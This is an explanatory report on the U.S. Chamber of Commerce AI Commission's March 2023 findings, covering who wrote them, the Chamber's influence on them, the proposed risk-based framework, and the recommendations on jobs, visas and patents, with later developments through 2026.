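# The U.S. Chamber of Commerce AI Commission's report of March 2023

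## Who wrote the report and how

On March 9, 2023, a commission that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had set up released about 120 pages of findings and recommendations on how the United States should govern artificial intelligence (AI). The report, *Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation*, is named after the body that wrote it. Its central finding is that a failure to regulate AI "will harm the economy", could weaken individual rights and would hold back useful technology. Yet it recommends enforcing existing laws, writing new ones only to fill gaps, and relying on voluntary industry practice for much of the rest.

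### The Chamber and its technology arm

The Chamber is a private federation of businesses, not part of the government. In notices such as *U.S. Chamber Welcomes Two New Members to Chamber of Commerce Committee*, it describes itself as the largest business organization in the world, with members ranging from small firms and local chambers to leading industry associations. Its staff represent these members in Washington by writing to congressional committees, filing comments when federal agencies ask for them, and working with the heads of other trade groups. *U.S. Chamber's Association Committee of 100 Welcomes Seven New Members* (2025) acknowledges those leaders' help with the Chamber's "pro-business advocacy, lobbying and coalition work."

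The Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC), which handles technology policy for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, published the report. The Chamber's *Chamber Technology Engagement Center* page states that C_TEC's mission is to show that technology is everywhere and to communicate "how it benefits everyone". C_TEC had a record of supporting voluntary rules for AI. In a September 2021 filing, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) backed the voluntary risk framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, was then planning.

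The finding made news because a lobby like this does not often ask the government to regulate its members. Only five months earlier, the White House had published a set of AI principles and the Chamber had attacked them. In its press release for the report, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) repeated its complaint that the principles "would hamper America's ability to compete globally" and would subject basic computing systems to oversight. The press release also changed the Commission's headline warning about a failure to regulate into one about a failure to "smartly regulate".

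The Chamber already supported some rules for AI. It had adopted AI principles in 2019, and its president, Suzanne Clark, asked for "reasonable and responsible rules" when she announced the Commission in the Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Launches Bipartisan Commission on Artificial Intelligence to Advance U.S. Leadership* (2022). The commissioners' bluntness was more surprising than any change in policy.

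### The law in early 2023

When the report came out, Congress had passed no general statute on AI, though older laws on discrimination, consumer protection and credit applied to companies that used it. The White House's nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, called for automated systems to be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, protect people's data, come with notice and an explanation, and leave people a human alternative. On January 26, 2023, NIST released version 1.0 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. New York City had gone further with Local Law 144, which forbade employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor had tested it for bias within the past year. Employers also had to notify candidates at least ten business days ahead. The law took effect on January 1, 2023, but the city had postponed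 enforcement until April 15. The EU AI Act was still a proposal. As the Commission's report describes it, the draft banned a few uses outright and listed eight areas, including education and employment, in which AI would count as high-risk and developers would have to assess their systems both before and after release.

Risk-based regulation, such as the EU proposal, is stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm. Soft law means non-binding standards, codes of conduct and best practices, such as NIST's framework. A technology-neutral law governs uses and outcomes without singling out a technique. The Americans with Disabilities Act is technology-neutral because it forbids an employer to discriminate whether a manager or an algorithm screens the applicants. New York's law applies only to automated tools, so it is not technology-neutral. Preemption means that federal law overrides state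 or local law. It appeals to businesses that dislike a "patchwork", the Chamber's usual word for differing state and local AI laws, because a single act of Congress could displace New York's rules and any others like them.

### The commissioners

The Chamber launched the Commission on January 18, 2022. Former U.S. Representatives John Delaney, a Democrat from Maryland, and Mike Ferguson, a Republican from New Jersey, chaired it.

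When the report appeared, five of the ten other commissioners worked for companies: Rachel Gillum for the software firm Salesforce, Jerry Jones for the data company LiveRamp, Shekar Katuri for Bank of America, Christina Montgomery for IBM and Osonde Osoba for LinkedIn. Alexandros Dimakis was a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, and Conrad Tucker was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The other three came from think tanks: Chris Meserole from the Brookings Institution, Brent Orrell from the American Enterprise Institute and Adam Thierer from the R Street Institute. At the commission's launch, Meserole had not yet joined and Osoba was still at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

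Most of the company commissioners held posts in ethics, privacy or fairness, so they knew the complaints about AI well. But nobody on the Commission worked for a union, a consumer group or a civil-rights organization. The Chamber's claim that it brought together business, academia and civil society is true only if think tanks count as civil society. Kashyap Kompella, an AI policy analyst, predicted in TechTarget's *New U.S. Chamber of Commerce commission to promote AI* that the Commission would express the views of the Chamber's stakeholders, and that the main question would be whether self-regulation was enough.

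### Hearings and requests for information

The Commission held five hearings between March and July 2022.

| Hearing | Date in 2022 | Witnesses listed | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | March 10 | 16 | Global competition, fairness |
| Cleveland | April 28 | 15 | Health care, the workforce |
| Palo Alto | May 9 | 21 | Ethical AI, effects on jobs |
| London | June 13 | 17 | Financial services, regulation, social effects |
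| Washington | July 21 | 17 | Intellectual property, national security, talent |

That makes 86 names. The commissioners gave the total as "over 87", and Tom Quaadman (2023), C_TEC's executive vice president, put it at 87 in a letter to a Senate subcommittee. About half the witnesses worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. Critics of the industry also testified, including Jacob Snow of the American Civil Liberties Union and Doug Bloch of the Teamsters, both in Palo Alto. Bloch, the only union official on the list, said he worried less about robots taking jobs than about algorithms supervising workers. Cheryl Oldham, the Chamber's own vice president for education policy, testified in Cleveland.

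The commissioners reported that many witnesses and respondents wanted new laws to provide regulatory certainty and protect civil rights, while others feared that prescriptive rules would stifle development and hurt American competitiveness.

The Commission also issued three requests for information, which were open to written comment from anyone. In the first, it asked how the law should define AI, whether each industry needs its own definition, and what was wrong with four existing definitions. In the second, on balancing fairness and innovation, it asked what should count as "high risk", whether anyone can truly eliminate bias from an AI system, and whether companies should have to disclose their use of AI to the government. In the third, it asked how AI would affect the workforce. Deloitte, U.S. Bank, several trade associations and C_TEC replied. Many of the footnotes to the second round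 cite only "Responses", without a name, so readers cannot tell who made the argument.

### The question of independence

The commissioners called their body independent. According to the cover, the report reflects only the Commission's views, and according to a footnote, the opinions are not those of the authors' employers. But C_TEC's president, David Hirschmann, wrote the foreword, and the first round of comments went to a Chamber email address. Chamber officials treated the work as the Chamber's own. After the last hearing, Quaadman called it "a critical next step in the U.S. Chamber's leadership" on AI, and in his letter to the Senate he wrote that "we commissioned" the Commission.

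The bigger problem is that C_TEC both published the report and submitted evidence as if it were an outside party. At least 48 of the report's 545 numbered footnotes cite that evidence, while about 16 cite evidence from the Association of Test Publishers, another frequent respondent. Michael Richards, the policy director who signed C_TEC's submissions, was also the contact for senators with questions about the finished report.

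The definition of AI shows how the borrowing worked. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Legal Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), C_TEC reviewed the definition in the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019. The act lists several kinds of system, and C_TEC thought the list too broad, since almost any complex program might count as solving a task that requires human-like planning or perception. It suggested either requiring a system to meet every criterion on the list or keeping only an edited version of the first. That criterion covers any system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, *or* that can learn from data, and C_TEC proposed changing "or" to "and".

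That one word would considerably narrow the law's reach. If a résumé screener learns from past hiring decisions and a recruiter reviews every score, the 2019 wording covers it because it learns, but C_TEC's version would exclude it because a human oversees it closely.

The commissioners did not adopt this definition or any other. They wrote that the country needs "a clear legal definition of AI" and gave six pieces of advice for drafting one. Two of the six repeat C_TEC's letter almost word for word: a definition should be flexible enough for technical progress yet precise enough for legal certainty, and it should not be overly broad but should focus on systems that "learn and adapt over time". Three more came from Deloitte and the Association of Test Publishers. The last, that a definition should address AI's effects on the public, such as discrimination, has no footnote. The Commission's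 advice therefore includes C_TEC's main idea, that the law should cover only systems that learn, but not the "and", which appears only in the discussion. Read strictly, even this milder wording could exclude a model that its maker trains once and never updates.

The commissioners' phrasing also makes C_TEC's views look more widely shared than the footnotes support. "Several stakeholders" object to the European definition, "some respondents" find the Canadian one too broad, and "others" applaud parts of the McCain text. In each case the only source is C_TEC's letter. The first passage also lists definitions like that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, among those that worried people, although C_TEC had called one version of the OECD's definition strong. Elsewhere, "one commenter" at the Cleveland hearing was, according to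 the footnote, Jerry Jones, who was a commissioner.

The advice on regulatory sandboxes contains an odder case. A sandbox is normally a controlled setting in which companies try out products with a regulator, but at one point the commissioners explain it as "establishing and strengthening regional hubs" for training and digital equity. C_TEC had already used those words in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments AI Global Competitiveness AI Commission* (2022) to answer a different question, about how to develop and keep local AI expertise.

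All this makes it hard to treat the report as an independent account of what business wants from AI law. But the commissioners did not accept everything that C_TEC sent them. In those same comments, C_TEC argued that in sectors that are already heavily regulated, such as finance, "further regulation may not be necessary". The Commission kept most of the sentence but changed the ending to leave open whether current requirements suffice or further regulation is necessary. It also recommended that people receive notice when an automated system is used on them, and an explanation of the outcome. For that recommendation it drew on the White House Blueprint, which the Chamber had attacked a few months before.

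## The case for regulating AI and the framework proposed

The commissioners' case for regulation rests mainly on trust. In the foreword to the full report, David Hirschmann calls it a "simple premise" that Americans will benefit from AI only if they trust it. The commissioners treated this as an economic matter, writing that too little regulation may lead to harm, legal uncertainty and low adoption. For instance, a bank that cannot tell whether a lending model is lawful may not buy it.

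The commissioners offer little evidence of public distrust. At the Washington hearing, a witness, Evangelos Razis, cited a 2021 survey in which a bipartisan majority of Americans wanted the government to oversee algorithms. Many respondents distrusted AI to process loan applications, make hiring decisions or drive vehicles. The commissioners did not name the pollster or give the percentages, but they concluded that federal leaders in a democracy should act on what most people demand.

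The commissioners had better support for their claim about bias. Dave DeCaprio, a co-founder of the health-care AI company ClosedLoop.ai, testified in Austin that without regulation existing health disparities would "get built into" AI models. This can happen without anyone intending it, because models learn from records of past care, which reflect who went without it. The commissioners also cited guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, that gave examples of algorithms with harmless purposes, such as allocating health care, that still produced racially biased results.

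The remaining argument for federal regulation is that while Congress waits, states and cities are producing an "uneven patchwork" of rules and the European Union is setting the benchmark for everyone else. A company might want a federal law for this reason alone, even if it saw no danger in AI. But the report's recommendations on regulation don't include preemption, without which a federal law would add to state and local rules instead of replacing them.

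### "Regulate" and "smartly regulate"

In its press release, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce added the word "smartly" to the commissioners' warning about failing to regulate AI. In the commissioners' version, which also appears in the Chamber's separate executive summary, the danger is that the government does nothing. With "smartly" added, a bad law also counts as a failure, so a lobby could oppose almost any bill and still agree with the finding.

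The word fits the rest of the report, since the commissioners also warned that too much regulation could slow innovation. The press release is firmer than the report on one point. The commissioners' last finding is a vague call for "policies to promote responsible AI", while in the press release the Chamber calls on the government to enforce existing laws and "craft new laws and rules".

### Existing law first

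The framework has five principles, each with a one-word label in the executive summary. A hypothetical case, not from the report, helps explain them. A retailer buys software that ranks job applicants. The software learned from the retailer's past hires and marks down anyone with a long gap between jobs, which hurts people who left work to raise a child or get medical treatment.

Under the report's "efficiency" principle, officials first apply existing laws. The Americans with Disabilities Act, for example, already covers some uses of hiring software. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, issued guidance on this in May 2022. An employer may break the law if its software screens out a disabled person who could do the job with a reasonable accommodation, even if the employer bought the software from another company.

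So the retailer could be liable without any new statute. But the commissioners admitted that the government lacks the staff and expertise to enforce existing laws. They cited Stanford University researchers who found a "serious resource shortage" in how federal agencies had carried out earlier AI laws and executive orders, and they asked for more money.

They also left open "where AI liability ultimately resides", although they leaned toward placing it on the customer. They argued that the company deploying a general-purpose tool decides how to configure it and what to do with its predictions, so any AI law should separate that company's duties from the developer's. In the illustration, this would put most of the burden on the retailer, even if only the vendor understands why the software penalizes career gaps.

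### Filling gaps

The "neutrality" principle is to write new law where existing law falls short, and to avoid overreach. In the retailer's case, existing law falls short because a rejected applicant may never learn that software ranked her, so she does not know she has anything to complain about. Because AI can be a "black box", the commissioners wrote, regulation "is necessary to mandate some form of information and disclosure requirements". This is the framework's firmest demand for new law, and it follows from their preference for existing law, since a discrimination statute cannot be enforced against a decision that nobody can see.

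The principle for creating new AI laws is more restrictive in the executive summary than in the full report, where the commissioners say that legislators should create them "as necessary" and add that this does not preclude further requirements. The summary says "only as necessary" and omits that qualification. It also says that laws should be technology-neutral, a point that comes later in the full report, among the detailed recommendations.

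The commissioners argued for restraint by pointing to the internet, which they said had done best, "with some exceptions", under light regulation. They did not name the exceptions. They returned to the comparison in a later chapter and attributed it to "some", but the footnotes for it all cite one opinion article by Adam Thierer, one of the commissioners.

The commissioners' example of a gap in existing law is the sexual deepfake, a fabricated sexual image or video of a real person. Almost every state had a law against sharing intimate images without consent, but few laws covered fabricated ones. The commissioners suggested amending the laws to include them.

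Congress has since closed much of this gap. The Take It Down Act, which passed the House by 409 votes to 2 and became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people, real or fabricated, without their consent. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act amends the Communications Act of 1934 and covers forgeries made with AI or any other software, so it closely follows the commissioners' method, though they had state laws in mind. It does not cover someone who makes such an image but never publishes it or threatens to. Although the act met almost no opposition in Congress, it became law more than two years after the report.

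### Scaling rules to risk

The "proportionality" principle is the risk-based approach, and the commissioners proposed three tiers:

| Tier | What would apply |
|---|---|
| Low to medium risk | Industry standards, codes of conduct and other soft law |
| High risk | Legal safeguards and disclosure requirements before the system reaches the public |
| Unacceptable risk | A ban, for uses that are already illegal or are extreme |

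The commission took its examples of extreme uses from the draft EU AI Act, which would prohibit social scoring, subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of children or mentally disabled people, and most live biometric identification by the police. It opposed broader bans because other countries would carry on with the technology.

Most of the difficulty lies in the high-risk tier. The commissioners listed legal rights, safety, freedom, housing, education, employment and health care as areas that deserve attention. But a use in one of these areas would not automatically count as high-risk. The company would first have to carry out an impact assessment, a structured review of whom the system could harm and how badly. The retailer might conclude that the risk is modest if its software only sorts applications for a recruiter who reads them all, but it should rate the risk higher if the software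 rejects people by itself.

The commissioners preferred this to the European method of listing high-risk uses in advance, which they considered too broad. They objected that the draft act covered "all AI uses within" fields such as education and employment. This overstated the scope of the EU's proposal, which the report correctly describes 25 pages later as covering "certain AI systems" in eight fields.

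The commission acknowledged a large gap in its approach, "who defines and classifies risk", and the question of what to do when a system's risk changes over time, but it resolved neither. In practice, the company that wants to use the system would judge the risk first, because it would write the assessment.

An outside auditor could check that judgment, but the commissioners advised against requiring third-party audits until there are agreed standards. They argued that without standards, companies could shop around for a lenient auditor, and that no professional body existed to train auditors or hold them to a code of ethics. This worry is fair, but it applies just as much to companies that assess themselves, which also have an obvious conflict of interest. Part of the argument was out of date. The commissioners wrote that NIST's risk framework was "still under development", although they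 report its release in a later chapter. The international standards they mentioned, however, were still unfinished.

New York's hiring law shows what an outside audit can add. Suppose the retailer's software selects 40 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women. Under the city's proposed rules, an independent auditor would divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The "impact ratio" for women would be 0.24 / 0.40, or 0.6. The retailer would have to post a summary of the results on its website. The audit would not cover the disabled applicants, because the rules apply only to sex, race and ethnicity. A thorough impact assessment could catch both problems, but the retailer would conduct it itself.

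The commissioners proposed some checks. Companies might have to disclose their assessments so that an agency or a third party could evaluate them, and those that investigate thoroughly might receive a "safe harbor", meaning some protection from liability. The report words both ideas tentatively ("may be necessary", "may consider").

According to the report, many civil society groups wanted a stronger framework that would require whoever develops or deploys an AI system to prove that it does not violate people's rights. The proposed framework partly meets this demand. It would make developers and deployers responsible for addressing harm in high-risk uses, but only after someone has classified their system as high-risk.

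### Coordinating the agencies

The summary uses "collegiality" to mean spreading oversight across existing agencies and making them work together. Some witnesses wanted to copy the Food and Drug Administration, where experts review products before they go on sale. The commissioners replied that the FDA's slow reviews often delay lifesaving treatments. They preferred to let each agency handle AI in its own field, because the people who understand medical devices are unlikely to understand credit scoring.

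The commissioners recognized that individual agencies lack the expertise to deal with generative models, which produce text and images, serve as the base for many other products, and cut across every field. So they suggested that Congress consider an interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American companies for national security risks. A lead agency would chair the new body, and each member agency would send an official responsible for AI, with real authority and a budget.

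The proposed AI body only loosely resembles CFIUS, which reviews individual deals that the president can then block. The commissioners wanted their body to coordinate standards and rules, and they did not mention reviewing individual systems or stopping a release. The proposal takes up one paragraph of the full report and does not appear in the executive summary.

NIST would have a larger role. The commissioners thought it "uniquely suited" to keep definitions and standards consistent across agencies. They also wanted policymakers to use NIST's framework to divide duties between developers and deployers and to guide low-risk uses, and named the agency as a possible reviewer of companies' impact assessments. NIST has respected technical staff, but it does not regulate companies and cannot fine them. In the retailer's case, the EEOC would handle the discrimination, and the FTC could pursue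 the vendor if it had advertised the software as unbiased without evidence. NIST would help both agencies use the same definition of "bias".

### Encouraging private-sector approaches

The "flexibility" principle encourages soft law, which companies, technical experts, civil society and the government would develop together. For example, makers of hiring software might agree on a way to test whether their products penalize career gaps, and revise the test as the products change. The commissioners argued that an industry knows the risks in its own field better than legislators do.

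In their chapter on fairness, the commissioners recommended a 2021 framework from BSA, a trade association of software companies, as a model for others, but they did not propose a law. The framework calls for several levels of internal review, staff training, accountability for developers and records of how a system was built. If bias turns up after these steps, the developer can adjust the system's outputs to reduce it.

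The chapter raises a practical problem that any law would face. To calculate the impact ratio for women, somebody has to know which applicants are women, and privacy rules discourage companies from collecting that information. C_TEC made this point in its evidence, as did witnesses at a New York City hearing on the hiring law, but the commissioners proposed no solution.

### Transparency and privacy

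The commissioners came closest to giving people new rights in their recommendation on transparency. Besides the notice and explanation they took from the White House Blueprint, they wanted people to be able to ask for an accommodation when an AI tool evaluates them, and to find out what data a company has collected about them. The recommendation's heading also includes "redress, and remediation", but the text beneath it does not say how anyone would get a wrong decision reversed.

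The commissioners cited New York City's law as an example of letting applicants request an alternative to the automated tool. But in their chapter on the law, they note that the city's proposed rules don't require an employer to provide one, so the right to ask may be worth little.

They were less sure how much companies should have to tell the government. DeCaprio suggested that regulators first require everyone to explain what they are doing, then decide where rules are needed. C_TEC wanted to limit disclosure requirements to high-risk uses and warned that a government clearinghouse could expose trade secrets. Others pointed out that companies already hand over proprietary data when they seek drug approval. The law firm BakerHostetler noted in a summary on JD Supra that the commissioners had cited its attorneys' work on soft law, including an article on the problems of a "one-size-fits-all"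 approach to transparency.

The commissioners wrote that to stay competitive, the United States "must pass its own robust federal privacy law". They described one bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, as a major step forward. It would have required large data holders to assess potentially harmful algorithms every year and send the results to the FTC. The commissioners wrote as if the bill were still pending, but it had lapsed when the previous Congress ended in January 2023. Despite calling for a privacy law, they left it out of their recommendations for an AI framework, where they instead called for wider access to public data and for technologies that let organizations share data safely.

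The framework's clearest duties fall on the government. The commissioners wanted agencies to vet AI systems for accuracy and impact before using them in high-risk settings, and to report on how they buy and use such systems. Contractors would have to disclose information about the data and design behind their algorithms. A company that sold the same software only to private customers would not have to do so unless the software's use counted as high-risk.

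### The risks considered

Nearly all the civilian harms in the report affect identifiable people: discrimination, lost privacy (especially for children), lost jobs, unsafe products, and unfair decisions about loans, housing or medical care. These problems were well documented in 2023, and existing law already addressed many of them, which helps explain why the commissioners thought existing law was a good place to start.

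The commission did not discuss catastrophic risk from civilian AI, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that its developers can no longer control. The report uses the word "catastrophic" only for military systems. The commission came closest in its advice on bans, where it allowed that the government might keep some areas of AI under its own control, as it does with nuclear technology. The commission did not say which areas, or how to identify them.

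The framework sorts AI systems by how people use them and by their effect on individuals and communities, and it assumes that the developer of a general tool often cannot know what its customers will do. This approach works well enough for hiring software but badly for a general-purpose model that is dangerous because of what it can do, since the danger may exist before any customer has chosen a use. The commissioners recognized that generative models needed special coordination but proposed no special duties for the companies that build them.

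### Law and self-regulation

In explaining the last principle, the commissioners wrote that the country will "largely rely on self-policing and self-regulation" because AI changes so fast. This is in tension with the report's warning about the failure to regulate. The commissioners repeated the sentence in large type and recommended that policymakers encourage the practice, so it may be more than a forecast.

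The commission argued that soft law can keep pace with technology, while a statute may be out of date soon after it passes. It added that relying on soft law does not rule out new statutes to protect the public. The argument about pace is persuasive for technical detail. For example, Congress can forbid discriminatory hiring and leave the method of testing to a standard that engineers revise every year.

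The report is less persuasive about enforcement. A voluntary code does little to restrain a company that ignores it, and the retailer in the illustration has no commercial reason to tell rejected applicants about its software. The commissioners evidently understood this, since they asked for mandatory disclosure.

The commissioners were also inconsistent about what soft law is for. In the section on risk tiers, they write that it should "supplement rules and standards". A few pages later, they suggest that policymakers support industry frameworks "as an alternative to rulemaking", partly to reduce the risk of "onerous" rules. If soft law supplements rules, a company can use an industry standard to work out how to meet its legal duty, but if soft law replaces rules, the company may have only the standard to follow.

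The mandatory parts would still have been a real change, because in March 2023 no general federal law required private companies to assess the impact of high-risk AI or to tell people when it had been used to evaluate them. Congress would have had to pass such a law, or agencies would have had to find the authority in existing ones. The commissioners did not draft a bill, set a deadline for reviewing existing law, or offer a test for deciding when self-regulation had failed.

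## Recommendations on workforce, competitiveness and national security

About 35 pages of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce report concern jobs, foreign competition and defense. In them, the commissioners asked the government to retrain workers, admit more foreign engineers, clarify patent law and pay for better testing of military AI. They asked much less of companies. The separate executive summary omits some of the boldest proposals, which makes the Commission seem more cautious than it was.

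### AI and jobs

The commissioners claimed that AI is "best positioned to augment the workforce, not replace it". They first cited predictions that, in their view, had failed. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of computerization over the next 20 years. The commissioners replied that employment had since grown by 16.4% for insurance underwriters, supposedly the job at highest risk, and fallen by 8.9% for recreational therapists, supposedly the job at lowest risk. They added that the consulting firm McKinsey said in 2017 that machines could take over about half of all work activities by 2055, but within a year cut its estimate to between zero and a third.

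Two occupations are a poor test of an estimate that covered 702. Underwriters were one of about a dozen jobs that Frey and Osborne rated at 99%. They also asked which jobs computers could technically do, not how many jobs employers would cut, and fewer than ten of the 20 years had passed.

The commissioners' next example was Amazon, which said it had added more than 520,000 robotic drive units and over a million jobs. But a fast-growing company can add jobs even if robots reduce the number of workers it needs for each package.

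The commission's medical examples are better. At the Cleveland Clinic, software that detects a blocked blood vessel in the brain alerts a team of doctors, who confirm the diagnosis in a virtual chat room. During the pandemic, the clinic used algorithms to predict which COVID-19 patients would become sickest, so that nurses could reach them first. In both cases, AI helps people who still make the decisions. A hospital that is short of nurses has good reason to use AI this way, but a company that pays people for routine work may prefer to replace them. Later in the same chapter, the commissioners conceded that AI might affect law, journalism and computer coding, and that "certain jobs will be displaced".

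In August 2025, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of American payroll records. They found that since generative AI came into wide use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline. The losses were concentrated where AI tends to automate tasks instead of assisting with them. The cause is disputed, because higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom hit some of the same occupations.

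In October 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found no discernible disruption across the labor market. The two findings are compatible because young workers in a few occupations make up a small part of the workforce. The commissioners' claim therefore held up in 2025 for the economy as a whole, but it looked doubtful for people starting out in exposed jobs. Both studies predate the more capable AI agents of 2026.

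### Management by algorithm

The Teamsters' Doug Bloch worried mainly about supervision by algorithm, which employment figures do not measure. A warehouse worker, for example, may keep her job while software sets her pace and reports her for discipline. Bloch wanted workers to use collective bargaining and government regulation to gain a say over the technology and a share of the profit from their data.

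The commissioners quoted him at length and printed in large type his remark that talk of robots taking jobs was mostly "hyperbole", but the large-type version stops just before the sentence about algorithms. They placed his testimony under a recommendation about helping people understand AI's limits, which calls for "responsible AI" frameworks and training in how to use them, and lists "ethics and workforce impact" among the risks. They recommended nothing on bargaining, workers' data or automated discipline.

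### Schooling and retraining

The commissioners wanted schools to teach more mathematics and science, along with skills that are hard to automate, such as problem solving. The main obstacle, as described by Alex Koran, a witness in Cleveland, was that most AI teaching took place in after-school programs, summer camps and well-funded schools, and many schools had no computer science teacher. The commissioners proposed online lessons and AI tutoring for rural and poor districts, which would also need fast internet and suitable devices. They thought companies could lend staff to community colleges as teachers, and that the government could offer incentives like those that draw doctors to rural areas.

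For adults, the commission favored short courses, apprenticeships and technical schools over four-year degrees. It argued that many retraining programs have limited success because the training is too general, and that schools should design courses with companies that are hiring. To plan the training, it wanted employers to share data on the skills they expected to need. It also imagined a "gig economy" in which ordinary people label data for AI systems, but did not discuss what the work would pay.

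The Chamber's report wrongly states, as one of its examples, that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, "has established a digital service academy" to train government technologists, though that body had only proposed one.

### Benefits and taxes

One of the two workforce proposals that went well beyond training was a new benefit for workers displaced by AI. It would be modeled on Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal program that offered income support, wage subsidies and retraining to people who lost their jobs to imports or offshoring. The commissioners said policymakers "may need to consider" such a benefit, but did not mention that TAA had stopped taking new petitions in July 2022, when its authorization lapsed.

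TAA would be hard to copy for workers displaced by AI. Workers who wanted TAA petitioned the Labor Department, which investigated whether trade had contributed to the layoffs. Proving that AI caused a layoff would often be harder, because a company can adopt software gradually and blame weak sales. The Stanford study suggests another difficulty. If AI mainly reduces the hiring of young people, many of those it harms will never have held the job, so they could not claim a benefit for losing it.

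The commissioners also argued that the tax code favors spending on equipment and software over spending on workers' skills, which pushes companies to replace labor. For instance, an employer pays payroll tax on a clerk's wages but not on software that does the clerk's work. To reduce this bias, the commissioners suggested tax credits for small and medium-sized companies that teach AI skills on the job, but they did not name any tax break that Congress should cut. In 2025 Congress instead increased the tax advantage for equipment by permanently restoring companies' right to deduct its full cost in the first year.

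Both proposals make more sense if AI will replace many workers than if it will mostly assist them. Neither is in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce summary, where the commissioners asked only for programs that "help ease worker transitions" and for better incentives to retrain people.

### The "values competition" with China

China plans to become an AI superpower by 2030. The commissioners described its rivalry with the United States as a "values competition", a phrase from the testimony of Yll Bajraktari, who headed a think tank on technology and national security. They argued that the leading country sets the standards for AI and spreads its norms along with its products. Since China uses AI to watch its citizens and oppress minorities, they argued, an American lead would protect liberal values abroad.

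To keep the U.S. lead, the commission wanted the government to regulate lightly and invest more in AI and robotics, especially where private investors see too little profit. It rejected China's model for pursuing innovation without privacy and Europe's for putting privacy first at innovation's expense. It took its labels for these models, "techno-authoritarianism" and "techno-paternalism", from an opinion article by Adam Thierer, which it also cited on the internet's success under light regulation. Thierer also credited openness to immigration and plentiful venture capital, so the internet's success cannot show how much light regulation mattered.

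Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, testified in London that it was a "mistake" to compete with China instead of moving away from its authoritarian use of technology, and that democracies should work together to export democracy. Her objection matters because competing with China creates pressure to copy it. John Delaney, the Commission's co-chair, had said that China gains an advantage from its freer use of citizens' data, although he thought the United States would find it very hard to adopt a similar policy.

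The commissioners treated Véliz's testimony as more support for democratic values. They reported that a NATO official, Philip Lockwood, "echoed this sentiment", but Lockwood had said only that the West should show it is different from its adversaries, which it could do while still racing them. None of the commissioners' recommendations reflects Véliz's view that the race itself is a mistake.

The commissioners were also inconsistent about Europe. In the summary, they called the EU a "like-minded" partner with which the United States needs to reach agreement, but in the full report they wanted other countries' help in resisting "heavy-handed governance models seen in China or the EU". They preferred the flexible frameworks of the United Kingdom and Singapore, and suggested that Washington might eventually write such partnerships into trade agreements.

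### Foreign workers

The H-1B is the main U.S. visa for skilled workers in specialty occupations. The government offers 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, and each lasts three to six years. Karan Kanwar, the chief executive of Wing AI, testified that the visa system had been a bigger obstacle for him than money. Kanwar, who was born in India and went to university in the United States, needed six years of planning, $15,000 in legal fees and a 500-page petition to stay.

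The commissioners set out three options for granting H-1B visas to AI specialists. Candidates with a degree in data science, or studying for a master's in it, could receive preference for up to ten years, until the shortage eased. Congress could instead create a new H-1B category for AI specialists, or exempt them from the annual cap. Preference within the existing cap would leave fewer visas for applicants in other occupations, while an exemption would increase the total number of visas.

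Elsewhere in the report, the commissioners wanted to "significantly increase legal immigration", but in the summary they proposed only "targeted refinements" to the H-1B visa, for shortages that training cannot fix. They did not address the common objection, in either document, that employers use the visa to hire cheaper workers.

President Trump made that objection in September 2025, when he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas. Employers had typically paid $2,000 to $5,000. The Chamber sued in October, lost in a federal district court in December and appealed. In a separate suit by 20 states, a judge struck down the fee on June 8, 2026, as a tax that Congress had never authorized. Raymond reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (2026) that an appeals court refused in July to suspend the ruling. Trump nevertheless extended the fee requirement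 to September 2027, according to *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

In the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), the administration also proposed charging $103,265 for every petition under the annual cap. The 2025 fee does not apply to foreigners already in the country on student visas, but the new one would apply to many of them, including the data science graduates the commissioners wanted to favor. The Chamber opposes the new fee. Shen (2026), in *Comment to DHS’s NPRM Imposing Fee of $103,265*, pointed out on the Chamber's behalf that the department itself acknowledges a fall of more than 90% in petitions for workers who apply through consulates. The Chamber's later lobbying on immigration has closely followed the Commission's advice.

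### Patents

By 2020, about 18% of applications for utility patents, which cover inventions, involved AI. The commissioners said the volume and complexity of these applications had caused long delays. They also wrote that "many believe" China overtook the United States in international patent filings by stealing American inventions, but their footnote cites only one witness.

The commission's main complaint was about Section 101 of the patent code, which defines what kinds of invention can be patented. It wrote that Congress had not readdressed the section since 1793. That is wrong. Much of the wording is that old, but Congress rewrote the patent code in 1952, creating Section 101 in its present form and replacing the word "art" with "process".

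AI inventions are hard to patent mostly because the courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court considered patents on using a computer as a middleman so that neither side of a trade could default on the other. The Court asked whether the claims were directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether they added an inventive concept. It held that running the idea on an ordinary computer added nothing inventive. Under this test, a patent on using machine learning to predict loan defaults would probably fail, while a new training method that needs less memory would have a better chance.

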